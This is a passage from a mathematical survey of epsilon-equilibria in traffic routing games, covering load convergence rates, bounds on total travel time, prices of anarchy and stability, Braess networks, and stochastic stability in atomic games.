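With one commodity that may use every route through the network, we can replace $K$ by an explicit number. For a link from junction $u$ to junction $v$, take the fastest way to $u$ followed by the link, and let the link's delay be how much longer this takes than the fastest way to $v$. Along any route, the delays add up to the time the route loses, so every link that $f'$ uses has a delay of at most ε. Replacing latencies by delays leaves the sum $\sum_e(x'_e-x_e)\,\ell_e(x'_e)$ unchanged, because the times to each junction cancel. The sum is therefore at most ε times the total load increase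 on links that gained traffic, which gives

$$\|x'-x\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt m}{c}$$

for a network with $m$ links.

On large networks, the linear bound is tighter than the square-root bound only when ε is tiny, specifically when $\varepsilon<cr/m$. For a city with 10,000 links, one unit of traffic and $c=20$ minutes, ε must be below 0.12 seconds. Real loads may be much closer to equilibrium than either bound guarantees, but at a tolerance of one minute, the linear rate alone gives no reason to expect this.

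The faster rate also depends on the limit applying to each driver individually. Under the average rule, the error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ both on Pigou's roads and in a single copy from the chain, where both roads slow down with traffic.

### What small slopes do

Both bounds grow as $c$ shrinks, and Cominetti and colleagues give a network in which the actual error also grows. Two groups of drivers are heading for the same destination. Each group can take its own outer road, or its own approach road to a central road that both groups share. Suppose each group has 22,000 drivers, the central road takes one minute per thousand vehicles on it, and every other road takes 0.1 minutes per thousand.

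At the exact equilibrium, 1,000 drivers from each group take the central road and every trip takes 2.1 minutes. Now suppose 2,000 drivers from the first group take it and none from the second. Their trips take 2.2 minutes, and each driver could save 0.2 minutes by switching to the first group's outer road. Drivers in the second group also take 2.2 minutes on their outer road and could save 0.2 minutes by switching to the central road. This is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.2 minutes (12 seconds), although the first group's traffic on the central road is twice what it is at the exact equilibrium and the second group's is zero.

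The central road carries 2,000 vehicles in both cases, so its steep latency doesn't limit how much of its traffic the groups can exchange. Only the latencies of the flatter roads do that. If the groups are large enough and the flatter roads have slope $\beta$, each group's traffic on the central road can shift by $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

A slope can also be zero at a single point, as in the earlier example of a road with latency $1+x^4$ next to one that always takes an hour. If the first road has latency $1+x^d$, an additive ε-equilibrium can have up to $\varepsilon^{1/d}$ of the traffic on it, while the exact equilibrium has none.

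| Degree $d$ | Most traffic on the first road, ε = 36 seconds | Most traffic on the first road, ε = 0.36 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 40% |

For degree ten, a tolerance of about a third of a second allows 40% of drivers onto the first road, which is empty in the exact flow. But travel times hardly change, because that road never takes more than ε longer than an hour.

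On a fixed network, loads converge at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{1/d}$ if every latency changes by at least a constant times $|x-y|^d$ when the load changes from $x$ to $y$. The proof is the same as for the linear rate, with this condition in place of the minimum slope. The common degree-four formula for road travel times satisfies the condition, so loads on networks that use it converge at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

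The example only works if the empty road happens to be exactly as fast as the busy one. If it is slower by some gap, nobody uses it once ε is smaller than the gap. But at realistic tolerances, a near tie is almost as bad as an exact one. With degree four, a tolerance of 36 seconds and a gap of 18 seconds, the empty road can still attract 27% of the traffic, compared with 32% when there is no gap.

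### Changes in latencies and demand

The same bounds apply when a planner's latency functions are slightly wrong. Suppose each road's latency is off by at most η and no route has more than $k$ roads. Route times are then off by at most $k\eta$. As with disturbed travel times, an exact equilibrium of the planner's model is therefore an additive $2k\eta$-equilibrium of the true game. If the true latencies have slope at least $c$, the planner's loads are within $\sqrt{2k\eta r/c}$ of the true equilibrium loads. On a fixed network, the error in the loads is at most proportional to η.

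An error in demand needs a separate argument, because the two equilibria carry different amounts of traffic. Cominetti and colleagues scale each commodity's flow up or down to the other demand before comparing costs. If the demands differ by $\Delta$ in total and no route can ever take longer than $C$, they find

$$\|x'-x\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2C\Delta}{c}}.$$

With one commodity, Englert and colleagues give a stronger bound for each road, showing that the load on it changes by no more than the demand does, whatever the slopes. They have no such bound for several commodities.

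The compactness argument still works when demands and latency functions change together, as Wu and Möhring show. It needs only continuous, nondecreasing latencies.

Wang and colleagues use the potential to explain why equilibrium travel times are continuous in demand. Let $V$ be the smallest value of Beckmann's potential for given demands $r_1,r_2,\dots$ They prove that $V$ is convex and continuously differentiable when all demands are positive, and that

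$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r_i}=\text{the equilibrium travel time of commodity } i.$$

Adding a little demand raises the minimum potential $V$ by the total travel time of the added drivers. On Pigou's roads, $V$ is $r^2/2$ for demand $r$ up to 1 and $r-\frac12$ beyond that, and its derivative is the travel time. In a 528-commodity model of the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case, the computed derivatives and travel times agreed to within $10^{-9}$.

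A convex function has second derivatives almost everywhere, so travel times are differentiable in demand except at a measure-zero set of kinks, like the one at $r=1$ on Pigou's roads.

Equilibrium loads can change less smoothly than travel times when the data change. Patriksson (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Traffic Equilibria*, characterises when equilibrium link loads have a directional derivative, which is a well-defined rate of change as the data move in a given direction. Later work that Wu and Möhring review shows that link latencies always have a directional derivative if the latency functions are differentiable, but loads may not. For example, if a toll worth η hours is added to the constant road, the exact load on the road with latency $1+x^d$ rises from zero to $\eta^{1/d}$. For $d>1$, this load is continuous in η, but its rate of change at $\eta=0$ is infinite.

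*Stability of user-equilibrium route flow solutions for the traffic assignment problem* (Lu and Nie, 2010) proves that the whole set of equilibrium route flows changes continuously with demand and the parameters of the latency functions, if latencies are continuous and strictly increasing. A planner who needs a single route flow can pick the one with maximum entropy, which spreads drivers as evenly as the loads allow and also changes continuously. The route flow that a standard algorithm returns may jump when demand or the parameters change slightly.

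A planner cannot tell from continuity whether the forecast will be too high or too low. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, determine in which games lower latencies or demands can never make any commodity's trips slower. They prove their result for piecewise linear latency functions, then use the continuity of equilibrium travel times to extend it to all continuous, nondecreasing ones. For one commodity that can use every route through a network without directed cycles, the paradox is impossible exactly when the network is series-parallel, meaning that one can build it by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

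With several commodities, even a simple network can fail. In an example based on theirs, one group of drivers can use road $a$ followed by road $b$, or a separate road $c$. A second group of the same size has to use $b$. Road $a$ takes five minutes, $c$ takes 20, and $b$ takes ten minutes for each group's worth of traffic on it. At equilibrium, half of the first group uses $a$ and $b$, and $b$ takes 15 minutes. If the time on $a$ drops to four minutes, 60% of the first group uses it, and $b$ slows to 16 minutes. A planner who underestimates the travel time on $a$ by a minute will therefore overestimate the second group's travel time by a minute.

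## How far can total travel time at an epsilon-equilibrium be from that at an exact one?

A planner deciding whether a new road is worth building may care less about the load on each road than about the social cost $C$, the total travel time of all drivers. All exact equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same social cost, even though their route flows can differ. The question is how far the ratio $C(f')/C(f)$ can be from 1 when $f$ is an exact equilibrium and $f'$ is an ε-equilibrium.

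Cheng and Jiang answer this for multiplicative ε when every latency is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ with nonnegative coefficients. To leading order in ε, they prove

$$1-\sqrt{d\varepsilon}\ \le\ \frac{C(f')}{C(f)}\ \le\ 1+\sqrt{d\varepsilon},$$

however many roads and commodities there are. Some games reach both limits. A tolerance of 1% can therefore change total travel time by about 10% when latencies are linear, and by about 20% when they have degree four.

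### A chain of ten Pigou networks

The chain of Pigou networks from the previous section also shows how a small tolerance can save a lot of time. In Cheng and Jiang's original version, the lower roads have constant latency. This example has ten copies in a row. Each upper road takes $6x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it, and each lower road always takes six minutes. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the upper road in every copy, so the trip takes an hour.

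As before, the drivers are split into equal groups, here ten, and each group takes the lower road in a different copy. Every upper road then carries 90% of the traffic and takes 5.4 minutes. Each driver uses nine upper roads and one lower road, so the trip takes $9\times5.4+6=54.6$ minutes. The fastest route, which uses only upper roads, takes 54 minutes. Everyone's trip is 36 seconds longer than that, so this is an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=1/90$, or about 1.1%. Yet everyone's trip is 9% shorter than at the exact equilibrium.

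The lower road takes six minutes, as the upper road did at the exact equilibrium, so a driver loses no time by taking the detour. The other groups' detours save the driver 36 seconds on each of their nine upper roads. On a single Pigou network, a driver has no other roads where other drivers' detours could save time, and the same tolerance reduces total travel time by only about 1.1%.

With $h$ copies, the same construction has $\varepsilon=1/(h(h-1))$ and reduces total travel time by a fraction $1/h-1/h^2$. When $h$ is large, the reduction is therefore about $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

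### Why the saving can't be larger

To prove the lower bound on $C(f')$, Cheng and Jiang compare both flows with an intermediate cost. Let $x_e$ and $x'_e$ be the loads under $f$ and $f'$, and let

$$C_{f'}(f)=\sum_e x_e\,\ell_e(x'_e)$$

be the total travel time of $f$ if every road kept the latency it has under $f'$. Then

$$C(f)-C(f')=\underbrace{\bigl(C(f)-C_{f'}(f)\bigr)}_{T}-\underbrace{\bigl(C(f')-C_{f'}(f)\bigr)}_{R}.$$

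$T$ is the time drivers would save if they kept their old routes but had the new latencies. $R$ is the time they lose by using the routes in $f'$ instead. In the chain, $T$ is six minutes per driver and $R$ is 36 seconds.

The tolerance limits $R$. Every driver in $f'$ is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the fastest route, so $C(f')\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C_{f'}(f)$, and therefore

$$R\ \le\ \varepsilon\,C_{f'}(f)=\varepsilon\,\bigl(C(f)-T\bigr).$$

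But a large $T$ also makes $R$ large. Let $D=\sum_e(x'_e-x_e)(\ell_e(x'_e)-\ell_e(x_e))$, which the basic inequality in the previous section bounds. Because $f$ is an exact equilibrium, rearranging its drivers as in $f'$ saves no travel time at the old latencies, which implies $R\ge D$.

It remains to compare $D$ with $T$. Only roads whose load falls can add to $T$. If the latency of such a road falls by a fraction $q_e$, the road adds $x_e\ell_e(x_e)\,q_e$ to $T$. It adds the same amount, multiplied by the fraction by which its load falls, to $D$. Halving the load on a road with a degree-$d$ latency divides the latency by at most $2^d$. More generally, to reduce the latency by a fraction $q$, the load has to fall by at least $1-(1-q)^{1/d}$. The road therefore adds at least $x_e\ell_e(x_e)\,\mu_d(q_e)$ to $D$, where

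$$\mu_d(q)=q\bigl(1-(1-q)^{1/d}\bigr).$$

The function $\mu_d$ is increasing and convex, so Jensen's inequality lets us replace the separate fractions $q_e$ by an average. Write $t=T/C(f)$. Then

$$\mu_d(t)\ \le\ \frac{D}{C(f)}\ \le\ \frac{R}{C(f)}\ \le\ \varepsilon(1-t).$$

For small $t$, $\mu_d(t)$ is about $t^2/d$, so $t$ can be at most about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. The exact maximum, which Cheng and Jiang call $\rho_d(\varepsilon)$, is the solution of $\mu_d(\rho)=\varepsilon(1-\rho)$.

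The cost ratio is $1-t+R/C(f)$, which is at least $1-t+\mu_d(t)$. This expression decreases as $t$ grows, until $t=d/(d+1)$. As long as $\rho_d(\varepsilon)$ is below that point, the worst case is $t=\rho_d(\varepsilon)$, and

$$\frac{C(f')}{C(f)}\ \ge\ 1-\rho_d(\varepsilon)+\mu_d(\rho_d(\varepsilon))=(1+\varepsilon)\bigl(1-\rho_d(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

For linear latencies, $\mu_1(t)=t^2$ and $\rho_1(\varepsilon)=\frac12\bigl(\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4\varepsilon}-\varepsilon\bigr)$. When $\varepsilon=1/90$, this gives $\rho_1=0.1$ and a lower bound of 0.91. The chain of ten copies reaches this bound exactly, so its saving is the largest possible in any game with linear latencies at that tolerance.

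### How much longer trips can get

Small losses can also add up to much longer trips for everyone. One example, from a family that Cheng and Jiang use, has 19 roads in a ring and 19 commodities of equal size. Each ring road takes one minute for every commodity's worth of traffic on it. Each commodity has a choice of two routes. The first uses ten consecutive ring roads, starting from a different road for each commodity. The second uses the other nine ring roads plus a private road that always takes nine minutes.

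If everyone takes the option with the private road, each ring road carries nine commodities. A trip takes $9\times9+9=90$ minutes, and the alternative would take just as long, so this is an exact equilibrium. If everyone takes ten ring roads, each ring road carries ten commodities and a trip takes 100 minutes. A driver who switched would need $9\times10+9=99$ minutes, saving one minute, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = $1/99$. Yet every trip is ten minutes longer than at the exact equilibrium, which makes total travel time 11% higher.

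If the private roads take ten minutes instead of nine, the same ring gives a saving. At the exact equilibrium, everyone then takes ten ring roads, and each trip takes 100 minutes. When everyone takes a private road, each trip takes 91 minutes and the fastest alternative takes 90, the same ratio as in the chain.

For the upper bound, Cheng and Jiang fix a cost ratio $\alpha=C(f')/C(f)$ above 1 and ask how small $R$ can be at that ratio. They minimise $R$ over the loads of both flows, subject to the condition that switching from $f$ to $f'$ would save nothing if latencies stayed as they are under $f$. The dual problem assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and every admissible choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on $R$. Because a polynomial is a sum of powers, it is enough to check one resource and one power at a time, so the bound does not depend on the network.

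For $\alpha$ up to $d+1$, the best multipliers give $R\ge(\alpha-1)(1-\alpha^{-1/d})\,C(f)$. The tolerance gives $R\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\alpha\,C(f)$. Together these require

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1\alpha\Bigr)\bigl(1-\alpha^{-1/d}\bigr)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For linear latencies, this means

$$\frac{C(f')}{C(f)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}},$$

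which is exactly $10/9$ at $\varepsilon=1/99$, as on the ring. This formula holds for ε up to $1/3$. At that point the multiplier on the equilibrium condition for $f$ reaches zero, and for larger ε, knowing that $f$ is an equilibrium no longer improves the bound.

### Why comparing with the optimum isn't enough

Before this work, one could bound the cost ratio by comparing each flow's social cost with OPT, the smallest possible social cost. The price of anarchy is the largest possible ratio of the social cost at equilibrium to OPT. For exact equilibria in nonatomic games with linear latencies, it is $4/3$, which Pigou's roads attain. Christodoulou and colleagues extended this bound to ε-equilibria and found that for linear latencies and ε up to 1, their social cost is at most $\frac{4(1+\varepsilon)}{3-\varepsilon}$ times OPT. Since OPT is at most $C(f)$, $C(f')$ is at most the same multiple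 of $C(f)$. $C(f')$ is also at least OPT, which is at least three quarters of $C(f)$. The cost ratio therefore lies between $3/4$ and $4(1+\varepsilon)/(3-\varepsilon)$.

The table compares these bounds with Cheng and Jiang's. The bounds for degree four come from the corresponding formulas for polynomials.

| Latencies | ε | Range of $C(f')/C(f)$ by Cheng and Jiang | Range from the price of anarchy |
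|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 0.990 to 1.010 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.914 to 1.11 | 0.75 to 1.35 |
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.84 to 1.28 | 0.75 to 1.42 |
| Degree 4 | 0.01 | 0.83 to 1.24 | 0.46 to 2.20 |
| Degree 4 | 0.05 | 0.70 to 1.66 | 0.46 to 2.40 |

As ε goes to zero, the range derived from the price of anarchy narrows only to between 0.75 and 1.33, because total travel time at an exact equilibrium can be a third higher than at the optimum. The lower limit is based on the possibility that total travel time at $f'$ is as low as at the optimum. This is impossible on Pigou's roads for any ε below 1, because at the optimum drivers on the constant road take twice as long as the others, so the optimum is not an ε-equilibrium. The upper limit comes from comparing $f'$ with the optimum instead of with $f$, so it stays above 1 even when $f'$ and $f$ are the same flow.

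Even Cheng and Jiang's range is wide when travel times are polynomials of degree four, as is common for roads, and the tolerance is 5%. The total could be anywhere from 30% below the exact forecast to 66% above it. These are worst cases over all networks, so the range for a particular city may be much narrower.

### The prices of anarchy and stability

Christodoulou and colleagues asked a different question, how well a system performs when its users are approximately selfish, and the optimum is the right benchmark for that. Besides the approximate price of anarchy, they studied the approximate price of stability, which compares the lowest total travel time at any ε-equilibrium with the optimum. This matters to a planner who can suggest routes but can't force anyone to take one that is much slower than an alternative.

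In nonatomic games, the two prices are equal at $\varepsilon=0$, since all exact equilibria cost the same. They separate as soon as drivers tolerate some loss. For polynomial latencies of degree $d$, the price of anarchy is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}-\frac{d}{(d+1)^{1+1/d}}\right)^{-1}\quad\text{for } \varepsilon\le(d+1)^{1/d}-1,$$

and $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$ for larger ε. The price of stability is

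$$\left((1+\varepsilon)\left(1-\frac{d}{d+1}\Bigl(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{d+1}\Bigr)^{1/d}\right)\right)^{-1}\quad\text{for } \varepsilon<d,$$

and 1 for larger ε.

The price of stability reaches 1 at $\varepsilon=d$ because the optimum is then an ε-equilibrium. At the optimum, every used route has the lowest marginal cost, which is its latency plus the delay an additional driver imposes on others. With degree-$d$ latencies, that delay is at most $d$ times the route's latency. A used route therefore takes at most $1+d$ times as long as any alternative.

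For smaller ε, Christodoulou and colleagues find ε-equilibria with low total travel time by changing the potential. They replace each latency $\ell_e$ with a function between $\ell_e/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\ell_e$, and show that any flow that minimises the resulting potential is an ε-equilibrium. The exact game has essentially one potential, but the tolerance allows many, and some of these are minimised by flows with lower total travel time.

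A tolerance doesn't help in every game. On Pigou's roads, suppose the constant road takes $1+\varepsilon$ hours instead of one. A driver on it is within the tolerance only if the other road takes at least an hour, which happens only when all the traffic is on that other road. The only ε-equilibrium therefore has everyone on the variable road, and this example attains the price of stability.

In atomic games, exact equilibria can have different costs, so the two prices differ even at $\varepsilon=0$. For linear latencies, Christodoulou and colleagues obtain the following values:

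| Worst-case ratio to the optimum, linear latencies | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonatomic, most expensive ε-equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Nonatomic, cheapest ε-equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Atomic, most expensive ε-equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.89 | 7.33 |
| Atomic, cheapest ε-equilibrium | 1.58 | between 1.42 and 1.49 | 1 |

Their upper and lower bounds on the atomic price of stability meet only at $\varepsilon=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$. A bound on the price of stability also doesn't limit how far an arbitrary ε-equilibrium can be from the exact one, because it guarantees only that some ε-equilibrium has low total travel time.

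### Series-parallel networks

The shape of the network affects how much a small tolerance can change total travel time, although it does not affect the price of anarchy for these latencies, since two parallel roads already attain it. Total travel time is more predictable for a single commodity on a series-parallel network.

On such a network, total travel time at an ε-equilibrium $f'$ is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that at an exact one, whatever the latency functions. Kleer and Schäfer (2017) first proved this in *Path Deviations Outperform Approximate Stability in Heterogeneous Congestion Games*. Suppose every trip takes $L$ at the exact equilibrium. Wherever the network splits into parallel parts, at least one part used at the exact equilibrium carries no more traffic under $f'$ than it did there. Choosing such a part at every split gives a route on which no road is busier under $f'$.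 That route takes at most $L$, so no driver in $f'$ takes longer than $(1+\varepsilon)L$. Two parallel roads with constant travel times of 1 and $1+\varepsilon$ hours attain the bound if everyone uses the slower one.

The reduction can be larger, depending on the depth $h$, the greatest number of roads on any route. Cheng and Jiang prove that every route takes at least $L/(1+h\varepsilon)$ under $f'$. In any part of the network that carries at least as much traffic as before, some drivers still need almost as long to get through. But when drivers pass through several parts in sequence, the slow drivers may be different in each part. In the chain, every copy has a slow lower road, but nobody takes more than one of them. The fastest route can therefore become a little faster with each additional road, which is why the bound depends on $h$. With ten copies and $\varepsilon=1/90$, the bound is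 54 minutes, which equals the fastest time in the chain.

For a fixed depth $h$, the largest reduction is about $h\varepsilon$. In a chain of ten copies with a tolerance of 0.01%, total travel time can fall by only about 0.1%, while in other networks with linear latencies it can fall by about 1%. For a chain to give a reduction of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, it must get longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

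### Braess networks

Total travel time can change a lot even when routes are short, if the network is not series-parallel. The smallest example is the network from Braess's paradox. Drivers go from $s$ to $t$ through junction $v$ or junction $w$. The roads from $s$ to $v$ and from $w$ to $t$ each take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them. The roads from $s$ to $w$ and from $v$ to $t$ each always take half an hour, and a shortcut from $v$ to $w$ takes no time.

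At the exact equilibrium, half the drivers go through $v$ only and half through $w$ only, and everyone needs an hour. If everyone uses the shortcut, both variable roads take an hour, so the trip takes two hours. One driver who skipped the shortcut would need an hour and a half. Everyone using the shortcut is therefore an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=1/3$, and its total travel time is double that of the exact equilibrium. On a series-parallel network, the same ε could increase total travel time by at most a third.

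Larger networks of this type replace each of $v$ and $w$ with $k$ junctions, and their routes still have at most three roads. Cheng and Jiang use them to get both increases and decreases in total travel time of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ with a single commodity. With $k=9$ and linear latencies, the network has 20 junctions and gives the same 11% increase as the ring at $\varepsilon=1/99$.

The limit on the degree of the latencies is also necessary here. If latencies can be any continuous, nondecreasing functions, then for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, some Braess networks have ε-equilibria whose total travel time is almost zero compared with that at the exact equilibrium, and others have ε-equilibria whose total travel time is arbitrarily many times greater. In each fixed game, total travel time still converges to its value at the exact equilibrium as ε goes to zero, but without a limit on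 the degree or on the network, no single rate of convergence holds for all games.

### The stability ratio

Kleer and Schäfer limit the size of the network instead of the steepness of the latencies. Their stability ratio is the largest possible value of $C(f')/C(f)$ for a given game. With one commodity and $n$ junctions, they prove that it is at most

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon n}\qquad\text{if } \varepsilon<\frac1n.$$

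The bound comes from comparing the two flows along a zigzag path from origin to destination. The path follows roads forwards where $f'$ carries no more traffic than $f$, and backwards where $f'$ carries more. If it has $q$ backward roads, the bound is $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon q)$. On a series-parallel network, some such path has no backward roads, so the bound is again $1+\varepsilon$.

On the Braess networks, $q=k$ is the exact worst case, and the ratio becomes unbounded once $\varepsilon\ge1/k$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the largest increase in total travel time is 2% with four junctions and 11% with 20. With 202 junctions, the increase is unbounded if latencies can be arbitrarily steep, but Cheng and Jiang's bound still limits it to 11% if they are linear. Bounds based on network size are therefore more useful for small networks, while those based on the degree of the latency functions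 are more useful for large ones. For a city with thousands of junctions and a tolerance of 5%, $\varepsilon n$ is far above 1, so Kleer and Schäfer's general bound doesn't apply.

When drivers have different tolerances on a series-parallel network with one commodity, total travel time exceeds that at an exact equilibrium by at most their average tolerance. If half the drivers accept routes 2% slower than the fastest and half accept 12%, total travel time can rise by at most 7%. Treating every driver as having the widest tolerance would give a bound of 12%.

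The increase is smaller still if the losses come from distorted travel times that all drivers perceive, and drivers differ only in how strongly they respond to the distortion. With a single commodity and equally sensitive drivers, distortions of up to a fraction ε of each route's latency produce exactly the ε-equilibria. When sensitivity varies, a common distortion limits which combinations of routes drivers can choose. In the example with tolerances of 2% and 12%, the largest increase falls from 7% to 6%.

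### The price of satisficing

Takalloo and Kwon (2019), in *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria*, studied the same ratio of total travel times for satisficing drivers. They call its largest value the price of satisficing and use the approximate price of anarchy to bound it for polynomial latencies. They point out that for linear latencies this bound is $4/3$ at $\varepsilon=0$, where the true value is 1. For large $\varepsilon$, the bound is $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$, and a circular network that Christodoulou and colleagues devised attains it.

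For small ε, Takalloo and Kwon compare the ε-equilibrium with the exact equilibrium that would arise if all demands were $1+\varepsilon$ times as large. Increasing demands this way multiplies total travel time at the exact equilibrium by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$. They prove that total travel time at the ε-equilibrium is no higher than at this busier exact equilibrium if latencies respond strongly enough to the difference in traffic between the two.

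They left open whether the bound $(1+\varepsilon)^{d+1}$ holds without that condition. The bound fails on the Braess network with 20 junctions. With linear latencies and $\varepsilon=1/99$, it is about 1.02, but the ratio is 1.11.

Takalloo and Kwon also searched numerically for the worst ε-equilibria on two networks with latencies of degree four: one with nine junctions, and the Sioux Falls network, which has 24 junctions and 76 roads. The increases they found were far below $(1+\varepsilon)^5$, and they consider that bound too large to be useful for realistic road networks. The true worst cases may be higher, because the search covered only ε-equilibria that arise when drivers misjudge the travel times of individual roads, and the solver could stop at a local maximum.

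## What changes when each player is large enough to affect the others?

Exact equilibria of an atomic game can differ in total travel time, unlike those of a nonatomic game. Shrinking ε cannot remove this difference, because every exact equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, no matter how small ε is.

### A threshold for ε

If every player sticks to one strategy, an atomic game has finitely many states. Each state that is not an exact equilibrium has a largest saving that any one player could make by switching. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest of these largest savings. For any additive ε below $\varepsilon_0$, every pure ε-equilibrium is exact. If latencies are whole numbers, every saving is at least 1, so any ε below 1 is small enough. The ten drivers on two roads have costs in multiples of six minutes, so a tolerance of five minutes adds no equilibria.

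This threshold can be far below any realistic tolerance. With $n$ drivers on those two roads, it is $1/n$ hours, or about a third of a second for 10,000 drivers. If trips take a whole number of seconds and at most an hour, the multiplicative rule is guaranteed to give only exact equilibria when ε is below 1/3,600, or 0.03%. The average indifference band in Minneapolis was 6.56%. Finding an ε-equilibrium below the threshold is just as hard as finding an exact one.

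### Two drivers with two equilibria

Drivers A and B can each take a main road, which they share, or a private back road. The main road takes 10 minutes with one car on it and 20 with two. Each back road takes 16 minutes. To reach the main road, each driver goes through a junction on the other's back road. A single car passes a junction without delay, but if both cars use the same junction, each loses 10 minutes.

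| Choices | A's time | B's time | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the main road | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| A on the main road, B on a back road | 20 | 26 | 46 | 36 |
| A on a back road, B on the main road | 26 | 20 | 46 | 36 |
| Both on back roads | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |

The first and last states are exact equilibria. In the other two, the driver on the back road could save six minutes by switching, so for every ε below six minutes, the only pure ε-equilibria are the two exact ones. A forecaster who lets ε go to zero still cannot tell whether trips will take 16 minutes or 20.

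If drivers can randomise, there is no threshold for ε below which every ε-equilibrium is exact. Suppose B takes the main road with probability $p$. A needs 20 minutes on the main road whatever B does, and an average of $16+10p$ minutes on the back road. These times are equal at $p=0.4$, so a third exact equilibrium has both drivers taking the main road with probability 0.4. If every route a driver might take must have an average time within ε of the best, each probability can be anything from $0.4-\varepsilon/10$ to $0.4+\varepsilon/10$. Every positive ε, however small, therefore gives a continuum of mixed ε-equilibria. They still converge to exact equilibria as ε goes to zero, by the same compactness argument as for flows.

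Some bad equilibria persist only because players are indifferent. Cominetti and colleagues give an example on Braess's network, where the roads with constant travel times take an hour instead of half an hour. Two drivers, each controlling half the traffic, can both take the shortcut and need two hours, or take separate routes and need an hour and a half. In the slow equilibrium, either driver could skip the shortcut without losing any time. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) finds the same indifference in a class of worst cases for games with tolls. It also shows that the price of anarchy can improve if players must strictly prefer their equilibrium strategies. But the slow equilibrium of drivers A and B does not depend on indifference, because a driver who left it would lose six minutes.

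### Random mistakes and stochastic stability

One way to choose between equilibria is to ask where players spend their time if they keep making random mistakes. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced the idea of stochastic stability for this purpose. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time players spend in it does not go to zero as the noise goes to zero.

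Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, works this out for the logit rule, also called log-linear learning. At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders while the others keep their strategies. That player picks a strategy with cost $c$ with probability proportional to $e^{-c/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the noise level. Mistakes are therefore rarer the more they cost. If the game has an exact potential, as Rosenthal's games do, the long-run share of state $A$ is

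$$\pi(A)=\frac{e^{-\Phi(A)/\tau}}{\sum_{A'}e^{-\Phi(A')/\tau}}.$$

To see why, take two states that differ only in one player's strategy, and let Δ be the difference in that player's cost. The rule makes the switch to the lower-cost strategy $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ times as likely as the reverse switch. The potentials of the two states also differ by Δ, so under these shares, the players move equally often in both directions. As $\tau$ goes to zero, only the states with the lowest potential keep a positive share.

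For drivers A and B, the formula gives the shares below. The last column is the average number of times a driver reconsiders before both are first on the main road together, if both start on the back roads.

| Noise $\tau$ | Both on the main road | Both on back roads | Average number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 44% | 29% | 9 |
| 1 minute | 88% | 12% | 110 |
| 30 seconds | 98% | 2% | 6,000 |
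| 15 seconds | 99.97% | 0.03% | 18 million |

Vanishing noise selects the main road, even though each driver would save four minutes if both took the back roads. The potential counts the two cars on the main road as taking 10 and 20 minutes, but each takes 20. The game is a version of the stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but each has a safer option. The main road is safer here because it takes 20 minutes whatever the other driver does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) finds that vanishing noise also selects the safer option in a standard stag hunt.

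Selection takes longer when the noise is smaller. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds this time for potential games in general. Blume warns that the long run may be too long for economic analysis, and 18 million decisions is too long for commuters.

Noise also does not favor one state over another with equal potential. The 11 exact equilibria of the ten-driver game all have the same potential, and ten of them have a single driver on the second road. As the noise vanishes, the game spends an equal share of time in each equilibrium, so one driver is on the second road ten elevenths of the time.

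The result also depends on how players revise their choices and what mistakes they make. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show in *The logit-response dynamics* that the logit rule can fail to select the best potential in games without an exact potential, and most games with players of different sizes have none. In a later paper, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer call the original result, in which one player revises at a time, a "knife-edge result". If A and B instead chose the slower route with a fixed small probability, however much slower it was, they would spend equal time at both equilibria.

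A model of real traffic will be only approximately a potential game. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that, for a fixed noise level $\tau$, the long-run shares in a game within δ of a potential game approach those of the potential game as δ goes to zero. But *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) points out that the guaranteed error is of order $\delta/\tau$, so the guarantee gets weaker as the noise vanishes. A forecaster can therefore rely on selection by noise only if the modelling error is much smaller than the noise and the noise is much smaller than the gap in potential, which is only two minutes for A and B.

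### Fluctuating costs and the price of uncertainty

*The Price of Uncertainty* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2009) studies fluctuating latencies instead of random mistakes. At every step, an adversary multiplies or divides each latency by up to $1+\varepsilon$ and chooses which player moves. That player then makes a best response to the altered latencies. The price of uncertainty is the largest possible ratio of a later state's social cost to the starting state's, both measured with the original latencies.

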